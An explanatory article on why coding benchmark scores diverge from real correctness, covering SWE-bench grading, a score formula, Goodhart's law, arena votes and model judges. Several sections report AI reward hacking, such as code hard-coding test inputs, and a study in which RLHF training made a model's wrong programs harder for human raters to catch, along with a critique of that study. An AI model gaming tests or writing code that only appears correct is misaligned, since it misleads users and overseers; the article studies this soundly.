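# Why AI models can score well on coding benchmarks and still fail on the edge cases of real software

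## How a coding benchmark turns a program into a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed collection of programming tasks with a procedure for grading the answers. Researchers give each task to a language model or to a coding agent, which is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop. They then publish the percentage of answers that pass. AI companies quote these percentages when they release a model, and customers use them to guess how well the model will do on their own code.

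Customers want software that does what they asked for when real people use it. Nobody can check that directly for thousands of programs, so a benchmark measures something easier to check that should rise and fall with it, though it may not. Usually this is whether the program passes a set of tests, which are short pieces of code that run the program on a chosen input and check the result. Some benchmarks instead use a rater's approval or a vote between two answers. This substitute measure is the *proxy metric*, and what customers want is the *target*.

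Proxy and target tend to agree on the *happy path*, which is ordinary use with valid input and nothing going wrong. They are more likely to differ on an *edge case*, an unusual but possible input, state or combination of features that the program must still handle.

### What a task contains

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many current benchmarks follow. It collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It kept the accepted changes that resolved a written bug report or feature request and also edited the project's tests. It then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench Verified, the version that AI companies long quoted, is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers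 vetted for OpenAI.

A task has four parts: a request, a codebase, tests and a gold patch. In one task, the request is Grosse's bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, and the codebase is Django, a framework for building websites, as it stood before anyone fixed the bug. Grosse reported that Django accepted usernames with an invisible line break on the end. Django checked usernames against a pattern ending in `$`, which most programmers read as "the end of the text", but in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break.

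The gold patch is the human-written code change that the benchmark treats as the reference solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that the gold patch in this example changes two lines of one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the string. Django's *test_validators.py* tests that the username check accepts ordinary names such as "joe" and "jean-marc" and rejects "trailingnewline" followed by a line break.

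Grosse had suggested starting the pattern with `\A` instead of `^`. A Django contributor confirmed that the two behave identically in this setting and kept `^`. So at least two correct answers exist, and a grader that compared a model's code with the gold patch line by line would mark one of them wrong. Running tests avoids this problem if the tests check only behaviour.

### How SWE-bench grades an answer

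SWE-bench sorts its tests into two sets. The *fail-to-pass* tests, such as the check on "trailingnewline", fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in, so they check whether a change fulfills the request. The *pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the patch, and they check that the change has not broken anything that used to work. One in the same Django file checks that a seven-character password is too short. It has nothing to do with line breaks, so it should pass either way.

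The model gets the request and the codebase, but is not given either set of tests. These are *held-out tests*, used only for scoring, while *visible tests* are ones the model can see or run as it works. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the pass-to-pass tests come from the project's own test suite. The codebase normally includes an older version of that suite, so a coding agent can run many of the pass-to-pass tests, or something close to them, but not the new fail-to-pass tests.

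When the model has finished, the grading program goes through these steps:

1. It resets the codebase to its state before the fix and installs it.
2. It adds the new tests, then the model's patch. If the patch does not fit, the grader tries to repair its formatting once, and gives the task a zero if that fails too.
3. It runs the test files that the original pull request had edited and reads off a pass or a fail for each test. A test missing from the output counts as a fail.
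4. It marks the task as resolved if every test in both sets passed.

The benchmark gives no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that half a fix, a fix that breaks something else and no usable patch all count the same. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

This standard is strict for the tests a task has, but the median SWE-bench task has only one fail-to-pass test, alongside 51 pass-to-pass tests. In at least half of the tasks, then, a single test decides whether the new behaviour is right. The grader also runs only the test files that the pull request touched, so damage elsewhere in the codebase goes unnoticed. As Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, a developer wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix. The developer did not write them to judge other programs years later, some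 of which would be wrong, and others right, in ways the developer never considered.

So the grader can mark a wrong program as correct, which is a *false acceptance*, or a correct program as wrong, which is a *false rejection*.

### Where programs break in production

The Django line break is an edge case that somebody noticed and wrote a test for. Many more edge cases occur in production software, and most are of a few kinds.

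- Boundary and malformed input: zero, an empty list, the largest number allowed, text in the wrong format. Nguyễn, in *URLValidator accepts null characters in URLs*, reported in 2026 that Django's check on web addresses turned away tabs and line breaks but let through the null character, another invisible one.
- Features used together. A report in Django's bug tracker lists characters that turn into a space plus an accent when Django normalises text, that is, rewrites equivalent characters in one standard form. Stripping spaces works and so does normalising, but stripping first and normalising afterwards lets spaces back into usernames.
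- Concurrency, meaning several things happening at once. Two customers buy the last seat in the same instant; each request checks the stock, finds one seat and sells it.
- Partial failure. The card company takes the money and then the connection drops before the shop has recorded the order. A program that simply tries again may charge the customer twice.
- Hostile users. The `$` slip also turned up in Django's check on email addresses, and there Django's release notes treat it as a security hole. An attacker who can get a line break into a message header can start a new header of their own.
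- Unstated conventions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user complains that a setting called `copy` does nothing. The project chose to retire the setting with a warning. The request never mentions a warning.

Concurrency and partial failure are particularly hard to check with the usual test, which calls one function once on a machine where everything works. Unstated conventions cause a different problem, because the test itself can be wrong. The scikit-learn test checks for the exact wording of the warning, which the developers settled on in a discussion that the model cannot read. A program that made `copy` work as the user expected would fail this test, which is probably a false rejection.

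### Splitting a bill

A toy example has both errors in it. Suppose the request is: "Write a function that splits a bill evenly among a number of people, in whole cents." A model answers:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

The `//` is floor division, which divides and rounds down. The benchmark has two tests. Splitting 100 cents among 4 people should give 25 each, and splitting 90 among 3 should give 30 each. The program passes both, so the benchmark marks it as correct.

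If 3 people split 100 cents, the function returns 33, 33 and 33, which adds up to only 99. With zero people, it crashes with a division error. It also mishandles refunds, because Python's integer division rounds towards minus infinity. Splitting a bill of −100 cents among 3 people gives −34 each, so the restaurant refunds 102 cents.

The lost cent is barely an edge case. Two out of every three possible totals leave a remainder when split among three people, and nine out of ten do when split among ten. It looks like an edge case in the tests only because whoever wrote them chose round numbers, as people do. A third test, checking that the shares add up to 100 when 100 is split among three people, would have caught it.

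A better program gives the leftover cents to the first few people and returns 34, 33, 33. Suppose the benchmark's author adds a test that expects 33, 33, 34 because the reference solution puts the extra cent last. The better program now fails, even though the request didn't say who should pay the extra cent. The same problem arises when there are zero people. A program could reasonably return an empty list or a clear error message, and a test that accepts only one of these will reject programs that chose the other. Adding tests reduces false acceptances, but each new test can also reject correct programs by requiring something the request didn't specify.

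### The score as a formula

Three numbers are enough to connect the score with the truth. Let *p* be the share of a model's programs that are truly correct. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate, the share of its wrong programs that pass. Let *b* be the false rejection rate, the share of its correct programs that fail. A program can pass by being correct and escaping false rejection, which happens for a share *p*(1−*b*) of all programs, or by being wrong and slipping through, which happens for a share (1−*p*)*a*. The score *S* is the sum:

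$$S = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

This treats correctness as yes or no, which is a simplification, since a lost cent and a stolen database are both "wrong". It is good enough to show how a ranking can fail. Here are two models with invented numbers, each attempting 1,000 tasks:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct (*p*) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| False acceptance rate (*a*) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| False rejection rate (*b*) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
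| Correct programs that pass | 570 | 475 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 100 | 250 |
| Score (*S*) | 0.670 | 0.725 |

Model Y writes fewer correct programs than Model X but ranks higher. If a customer shipped every program that passed the tests, about one in seven of X's would be wrong, compared with about one in three of Y's.

The formula rearranges to *S* = *a* + *p*(1−*a*−*b*), so if the error rates *a* and *b* are the same for both models and add up to less than 1, the model with the higher *p* always gets the higher score. Bad tests then shrink the gap between the models without changing their order. With *a* at 0.25 and *b* at 0.05, a true lead of ten points shows up as seven. Model Y would score 0.60 at those rates, and would overtake X only if its own *a* rose above 0.39.

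The value of *a* depends on both the tests and the kinds of wrong programs a model writes. If most of those programs crash on the first call, almost any test will catch them and *a* will be low. But many will pass the same tests if they are like `split_bill`, which is tidy and works on round numbers.

Whether the score is too high or too low also depends on the model. The error in the score, *S* − *p*, equals (1−*p*)*a* − *pb*. A weak model writes many wrong programs that could pass and few correct ones that could fail, so its score is too high, while a strong model's score is too low. With X's error rates, the two effects cancel when *p* is about 0.83, and above that the benchmark understates how good the model is. Someone who has measured *a* and *b* can solve the equation for *p*, but measuring them requires finding out which programs are truly correct, which is the work the benchmark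 was meant to avoid.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy, where a statistical pattern tended to collapse as soon as the authorities relied on it for control.

Tuning a model until it passes a coding benchmark's tests can raise *a*, the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 50 of them correct. Of the 50 wrong ones, 10 pass the tests and 40 fail, so *a* is 0.20. If the tests reject no correct programs, the score is 60%. A developer then keeps adjusting the model until all 100 programs pass. The 10 wrong programs that already passed stay wrong, because nothing in the test results pointed to them. If all 40 failing programs were properly repaired, 90 programs are now correct. If only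 20 were repaired and the other 20 pass despite still being wrong, 70 are correct. In both cases the score is 100% and *a* is 1.00, because every remaining wrong program passes. The score therefore doesn't show whether 10 or 30 programs are wrong.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Two of them, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains them, fit this case well. One is *extremal* Goodhart, in which hard optimisation leads to cases where the proxy and the target are no longer correlated. For example, a version of `split_bill` could recognise the inputs 100 and 4, return four 25s, and handle 90 and 3 the same way. It would pass both tests but could not split any other bill. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising a score by means that do not serve its purpose.

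The other mechanism, *regressional* Goodhart, happens without any trick when people choose by a proxy that matches the target imperfectly. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone, for example, gets tall players who are less good than it expected from their height. Held-out tests make the lookup trick much harder, since a model can hardly hard-code answers to inputs it has never seen, but they do little about selection. A company that trains thirty versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score has selected partly for correct programs and partly for wrong ones that happen to pass.

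## Training a model on what human raters check

Human approval is another possible proxy for correct code. A rater reads a program, perhaps tries it on a few inputs, and decides whether it works. Raters miss bugs, just as tests do. AI companies also use human ratings to train their models, and this training could raise a model's ratings either by improving its code or by making its bugs harder for raters to find.

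In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran one experiment on programming and another on answering questions about stories to find out which of these happens. They concluded that training made the bugs and errors harder to find. Critics later found faults in the training code that seriously weaken the evidence from the story experiment and, to a lesser extent, the programming experiment.

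*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually works in three steps. People rate a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model. Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and expensive to rate every output during training.

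Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish three quantities:

- True correctness is whether the program solves the problem. They counted a program as correct if it passed every test in APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems with 34 tests each on average.
- The human rating is whether a person with limited time judges the program to be correct.
- The training reward is the automatic score that stands in for the human rating during training.

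A human rating is a proxy for correctness, and the training reward is a proxy for the rating. Training adjusts the model using only the reward, so the model can exploit a flaw in the reward without fooling anyone. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model from 2017 that earned high automatic scores for barely readable summaries. They wanted to know whether human raters who took no part in the training would be fooled too.

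### A reward made of two easy tests

For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, they found that raters checked programs mostly by writing tests, an average of 2.4 per program, with simple inputs and no large numbers or complicated text. So they gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest APPS tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. To find the simplest tests, they generated programs with the model before this training and chose the tests that the most programs passed.

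A test that most programs already pass catches few wrong programs. It probably covers a simple case, such as splitting 100 cents evenly among four people. A reward that copies the raters' habit of checking easy inputs also misses the errors they miss.

Wen and colleagues later measured how closely the reward correlated with their raters' verdicts, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The reward, based on two easy tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with the verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. True correctness, measured by the full set of tests, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

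That is a reasonable case for the substitution, but it's still a substitution. No human rating entered the programming model's training at any point.

### Ten students, ten minutes per program

Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters that is now long out of date. They first trained it to imitate the APPS reference solutions, which produced the *initial model*. They then trained the initial model on 2,165 problems with the two-test reward to get the *trained model*.

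The researchers hired 20 students, mostly in computer science and electronic engineering, and kept 10 after a trial round. They dropped people who pasted in chatbot answers or were very careless, for example by writing tests in the wrong input format. The raters judged programs from both models on 250 problems without knowing which model had written each program, and no rater saw the same problem twice. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They rated their confidence that the program was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. To encourage effort, the researchers paid $9 for a fully confident correct verdict and $1 for a fully confident wrong one.

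Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points from the initial model to the trained one, while true correctness barely changed. The raters' error rate, the share of their verdicts that disagreed with the full APPS tests, rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Since approval and error rose by almost the same amount while correctness stayed nearly flat, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

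The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that raters approved, was 29.6% for the initial model and 47.9% for the trained model. This rate is the quantity *a* in the formula for a benchmark score, with people in place of tests. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that both models got wrong, so the increase is not due to the models failing on different problems.

The raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more errors on the trained model. With only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049, the direction of the shift is more believable than its exact size. If training had made no difference, a shift this large would occur about one time in twenty.

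Wen and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded only for passing *all* the APPS tests, and had people rate it on 160 of the problems. Its correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the two-test reward. This control is probably the best evidence in the programming half, because it suggests that the cause was the easy tests rather than reinforcement learning in general.

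One weakness runs through all of these figures: "correct" here means passing the APPS tests, which may have false acceptances of their own.

### What the programs looked like

One APPS problem is about a cinema queue. Each customer holds a single 25, 50 or 100 rouble note, a ticket costs 25, and the clerk starts with no change. The program must determine whether the clerk can serve everyone in order.

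The initial model's program looked at the notes of the one or two customers just ahead, `b[i-1]` and `b[i-2]`, without checking that there were any. Nobody is ahead of the first customer, so in Python `b[i-1]` reads the note of the last person in the queue. Raters easily spotted this mistake, because running off the end of a list is one of the first edge cases that programmers look for. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it checked `i-2 >= 0` before looking two places back. The rater saw nothing suspicious, wrote five tests, and approved the program after it passed all five.

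Wen and colleagues found this pattern in several cases. The trained model's code had fewer snippets that look suspicious to experienced programmers, but the program as a whole could still fail on most inputs. In another pair of programs, the trained model's passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The initial model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but the rater rejected it because it failed the first test the rater wrote.

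The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check one at a time) and a higher cyclomatic complexity, which is a count of the separate paths through a program. Raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, and training had prepared the model for that kind of test.

"Mislead" is a strong word for this. Training favoured programs that pass easy tests, which are the kind raters write. The results can be explained without assuming that the model represented the raters at all, let alone aimed to deceive them. The outcome for someone who ships the approved program is the same whether or not the model had that aim.

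### The critique of the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning part of it. They noticed odd results, read the code and found that it cut off text during training. They posted their findings in December 2025. ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper in 2025, then published the findings in its 2026 blog track as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

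In the programming half, the code limited each problem description to 384 tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write. About a third of the descriptions were longer, so the model never received their endings. The code also stopped each answer at 384 tokens.

Both limits could also explain the strange programs. If long programs lose their endings and fail, training will favour dense code, which is harder for a rater to check. A model that sees only part of a problem may also write convoluted code to cover cases that the missing text might have ruled out. Chandna and colleagues raise this as a possibility but would be "somewhat surprised" if it accounted for most of the programming effect. The control run is also evidence against this explanation, assuming the run used the same limits. If cut-off text were the main cause, the version trained on all the tests should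 have fooled raters about as often.

The faults in the story experiment were much worse. The model had to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut the stories so short that, by Chandna and colleagues' estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

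Chandna and colleagues reran one version of this experiment, which used a reward model trained on public votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They supplied the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. Reward and correctness no longer diverged.

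It isn't clear which change caused this. When the researchers put the cuts back but kept the new model and prompts, the model learned very little, but rising reward no longer came with falling accuracy. So the effect was fragile even apart from the cuts. The researchers did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model.

Wen and colleagues replied in a section that Chandna and colleagues published with the online forum version of the critique. They wrote that they had deliberately built flawed rewards to imitate flawed supervision, and had never prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people. In the programming half, they meant to imitate raters' lack of time to write tests. They also argued that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

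This is a stronger answer to the charge that they engineered the deception than to the charge that the setup was unrealistic. The paper called its pipeline standard and did not mention the cuts, but it did disclose the two-test reward, and the programming result depends mainly on that reward.

The result for code is fairly narrow. After one small model was trained to pass the two easiest tests for each problem, ten students approved its wrong programs more often, but its programs were almost no more likely to be correct. The critique leaves the size of the effect in doubt, since nobody knows how the model would have turned out if it had been given every problem in full. The experiment also can't show what happens when developers train a model on real human ratings of code, because it didn't use any. Wen and colleagues have released the trained model, so other researchers could at least have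 new raters judge its programs.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general worry that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and separate evidence from outside programming supports it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and that in a test on product recommendations it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language.

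### How well programmers spot wrong code

The raters in the 2024 experiment were students working under time pressure, so more experienced people might have done better. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw a series of short functions, each paired with an assertion, and had to decide whether the assertion was right. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result and raises an error if it isn't.

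Participants in a study by Kaufman and colleagues recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so they accepted about half of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took 97 seconds on average to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to catch one. The study found no sign that experience or skill in Python helped. Written explanations didn't help overall, and incomplete ones made people more confident than no explanation.

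The assertion that fooled the most people was wrong about an edge case. The function returns the elements two lists share, without repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1] because it counts the repeated 1 twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognised the error. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud, and they mostly worked through a failing example to confirm an error they already suspected. Somebody who works like this will rarely find a bug in code that looks fine.

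Nobody had trained a model on these programmers' judgements, so this is how often people miss errors before any optimisation. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, and judging a single line differs from judging a whole program, though it should be easier.

Data from working software teams is less alarming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looks at one company's pull requests after reviewers had accepted them. If reviewers were letting more bugs through in AI-written changes, the developers who submitted those changes should have had more bugs to fix afterwards. They submitted a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also submitted a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The difference between the two figures was indistinguishable from zero. The study could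 not link a fix to the change that caused the bug, and it would miss any bug that went unnoticed for two weeks, as edge-case bugs often do.

### Weak tests as a training reward

The programming model was trained without human ratings, so the experiment is as similar to a newer method as it is to RLHF. In the newer method, which developers now commonly use to train coding agents, the reward depends only on tests. In several later experiments, researchers studied what happens when those tests are weak.

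Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. One group earned its reward by passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a different set of about 105 per task. In the main model, 2,821 programs earned a reward by passing the original tests but failed the larger set. A check of all of them confirmed that nearly half were wrong, while the rest had failed for other reasons, such as faults in the larger set.

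Yet on new tasks the two groups ended only 0.20 points apart, and the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training. The models already made the same mistakes before training, and the weak tests failed to filter them out. The effect was milder than the one Wen and colleagues found, where training on all the tests improved correctness and training on two did not. But Zhang's training was short and no people judged the programs, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the remaining bugs had become harder for a rater to see.

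Other papers did find that weak tests harm training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped suddenly midway through training when the data included problems with weak tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that better tests improved the training of a 32-billion-parameter model on contest problems. Contest problems tend to have more edge cases than short exercises, which might explain why weak tests do more harm there, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

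The experiment closest to current practice is from November 2026. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, as a coding agent on real GitHub issues. About a quarter of the distinct patches that passed the original tests were wrong. The researchers wrote new tests that caught a quarter of those wrong patches and trained the model again, but its scores on SWE-bench Verified and a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, did not change detectably.

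That may mean false acceptances do little damage in training. But three quarters of them still earned a reward, so the experiment fixed only part of the problem. The two benchmarks also grade patches with much the same kind of tests used in training. A model that had become better at avoiding subtle bugs could score the same as before, because its earlier, buggier patches might have passed too.

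## Developers' votes and model judges as a measure of code

Some leaderboards rank models by votes instead of tests. A visitor types a request, compares answers from two models, and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. Nobody has to define a good answer in advance, so votes can reward qualities that are hard to test, such as readability. But voters can't penalize an answer for failing an edge case they never try.

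### From votes to a rating

Most of these leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model *i* a strength β<sub>i</sub> and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

The site then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. LMArena, the largest such site, rescales them so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists LMArena's coding ratings from 18 September 2025, when GPT-5 had 1467 points and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had 1352. GPT-5's 115-point lead means odds of 10<sup>115/400</sup>, or about 1.94 to 1, so it should win 1.94/2.94 = 66% of the votes between the two.

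The formula depends only on the difference between two models' strengths, so a rating is relative to the other models. If every model on the leaderboard mishandles leap years, that shared failure doesn't lower any of their ratings.

The ratings above include a correction called style control, which estimates how much an answer's length and formatting sway voters and removes that effect. The correction moved Claude Opus 4 from 38 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11 points ahead. Presentation alone can therefore decide which of two strong models ranks higher, though the uncorrected votes aren't necessarily mistakes, since a well laid out answer can be more useful.

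### What a voter finds out in half a minute

Voters on most sites see only text. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that runs both programs before the vote. The voter gets two working web pages or games side by side and can click around in them and edit the code. The site shows nothing until both programs have finished running, so that a faster model gains no advantage.

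BigCodeArena opened in February 2025 with ten models, including o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected about 14,000 sessions in five months. The researchers dropped sessions with only one exchange and sessions in which no code ran, which left 4,731 votes. o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest. Voters could also choose "tie" or "both bad", but the rating treats the two the same, so it doesn't distinguish two programs that both fail from two that work equally well.

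By running a program, voters can tell whether it starts, looks right and has working main buttons. They learn much less about edge cases because they don't use it for long. Of 5,557 recorded sessions with a page or game, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. On pages built with React, the most common framework, people clicked about six times and pressed about twelve keys on average. The recordings leave out time spent reading code, so voters may have checked more than these figures suggest.

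One recorded user asked for an event planner. The user picked a date and a time, typed in a placeholder name and saw that the form worked. The user then asked for more emojis and brighter colours because the page looked "very boring", created a second event and checked that it appeared in the list. This is a sensible way to try out a new app, but it tests only the happy path.

A rough calculation shows how little a rare bug affects votes. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one writes programs that crash on one action in 200, a rate most businesses would not accept on a checkout page. A voter who tries six actions has about a 3% chance of seeing a crash. If everyone who sees one votes for the other model, and everyone else votes at random, the model without the bug wins 51.5% of the votes, a lead of about 10 Elo points. A model that wins 55% of the votes because its pages look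 nicer leads by 35 points.

The site tells every model to write a complete program in a single file and gives each run a fresh sandbox, so voters can't see how a change fits into a large codebase or what happens when a thousand customers use the program at once. Most requests were also for things that people can look at, with web design, games, creative coding and diagrams making up 63% of the total.

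To check the votes, Zhuo and colleagues had two experienced programmers judge 470 of the pairs again. The programmers had up to ten minutes per pair and had to run all the code. They agreed with the original vote in 80% and 86% of cases, and with each other in 83%, so the original votes were not careless. Where people disagreed, often both programs ran but differed in how they handled inputs, error messages or the order of steps, which is where edge cases tend to turn up. People can also agree on a vote and still all miss the same bug.

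### What votes contain besides correctness

Votes and tests rank models differently, which suggests that they measure different things. Zhuo and colleagues compared BigCodeArena's vote-based ranking with several others. Its correlation was 0.68 with LMArena's coding votes and 0.43 with BigCodeBench, a benchmark graded by tests. The comparisons covered at most ten models, so the correlation of 0.43 could easily be due to chance, as could the difference between the two figures. Zhong and colleagues point to a larger disagreement in Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between two suggestions inside their own code editor. Its rankings had a weak or negative correlation with scores on popular benchmarks.

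Zhong and colleagues, who first released their work in 2025 as *Vibe Checker*, think the missing factor is instruction-following, meaning whether the code respects requests about how it should be written. They added instructions that a program can check automatically to the tasks of two test-based benchmarks, BigCodeBench for everyday programming and LiveCodeBench for contest problems. Typical instructions limit lines to 79 characters, allow at most two branches per function or require a certain documentation format.

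They ran 31 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5, and gave each two scores. *Func* is the share of the original tasks on which the model's code passed the tests. *IF* is the share of tasks on which the model obeyed one added instruction. They then combined the two,

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{IF} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{Func}$$

and looked for the weight α at which the combined score best matched LMArena's coding ratings, which rest on more than 800,000 votes.

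A mix of instruction-following and test scores matched the ratings best on both benchmarks. For everyday programming, the best weight on instruction-following was 0.4 for correlation with the ratings themselves (Pearson) and 0.7 for correlation with the order of the models (Spearman). The best weights for contest problems were similar. Instruction-following alone predicted the order better than the tests alone for everyday programming, with a correlation more than 0.1 higher, but the tests did better for contest problems.

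GPT-5 and GPT-4o show why a second score, for instruction-following, might help. GPT-4o passed 49.8% of the original BigCodeBench tasks and GPT-5 passed 46.5%, although GPT-5's rating implies that voters preferred it to GPT-4o about two times in three. GPT-5 was well ahead on instruction-following, at least on contest problems, with 82% against GPT-4o's 61%.

This result calls for caution. Zhong and colleagues chose α on the same models they used to measure the match, and because α = 0 and α = 1 were among the options, the best mixture could not do worse than either score alone. They do report a clear margin, which is more than this guarantees. A bigger problem is that LMArena's voters never gave these instructions. Seven leading models all scored between 46% and 53% on BigCodeBench, so the tests hardly separated them. Instruction-following may predict votes only because it separates strong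 models from weaker ones, whatever the voters were judging.

The experiment also found that adding five style instructions lowered the models' test scores on everyday tasks, by about 6% on average when the instructions came all at once and by about 9% when they came one at a time. A developer who trains a model to please voters on style could therefore make its code somewhat less correct without noticing it in the votes.

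### Replacing the voter with a model

Votes are slow to collect, so many researchers use a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. Zhuo and colleagues tested 15 judges on the BigCodeArena votes, giving them either the code alone or the code plus the results of running it, such as error logs and screenshots. Each judge had to predict whether the voter had preferred answer A, answer B or neither, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

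| Judge | Agreement with voters, code only | With execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Execution results helped 13 of the 15 judges. The gains were largest for diagrams, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 56% to 77%, presumably because a diagram is easier to judge from a picture than from its code. The other two judges, both InternVL3 models, got worse, so some judges evidently can't use the extra material.

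These figures measure agreement with voters, not whether the judges were right about the code. The judges also saw only the opening screenshot of a page, so they had even less chance than a human voter of noticing a button that fails on the third click. Zhuo and colleagues nevertheless used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had agreed with voters 62% of the time, as the judge for an automatic leaderboard with 600 requests. Averaging over 600 requests will cancel out most random errors but not a bias towards one kind of answer.

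### Where judges and developers differ

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, looked for such biases. They collected real choices that developers had made between two options, about 500 in each of three settings: completing code inside a file, asking for code in a chat, and asking for an edit to existing code. Thirteen model judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then chose from the same pairs, seeing each pair twice with the order swapped.

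Many verdicts changed when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with developers on 68% of the completions where its verdict stayed the same, but on only 56% of all completions when changed verdicts are counted as misses. Among unchanged verdicts, the best judge reached 67% in chat and 56% for edits, where random guessing would get 50%. People didn't always agree with the developers either. On 30 pairs per setting, the majority of a group of annotators matched the original developer's choice in 83% of completions, 70% of chats and 67% of edits.

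To find out what drove the choices, Mittal and colleagues drew up ten properties for each setting, such as clarity or error handling. GPT-5.1 marked which answer in each pair was better on each property. They then fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, to estimate how much each property raises the odds of an answer being chosen. A positive gap between a judge's estimate and the developers' means that the judge gave the property more weight.

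| Setting | Judges gave more weight to | Judges gave less weight to |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Matching the expected behaviour (GPT-5 +0.57, GPT-5 mini +0.52) | Explicitness and clarity (GPT-5 −0.50, GPT-5 mini −0.58) |
| Chat | Explaining the code (o3-mini +0.33, GPT-4o +0.30) | Domain-specific detail (o3-mini −0.74, Prometheus 2 −0.70) |
| Edit | Conforming to standards (GPT-4o +0.36) | Explicitness and clarity (DeepSeek-R1 −0.53, Llama 3.1 70B −0.43) |

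A gap of 0.57 multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>0.57</sup>, or about 1.8. When one answer is better on expected behaviour and all else is equal, GPT-5 would choose it about 64% of the time if developers would choose it half the time.

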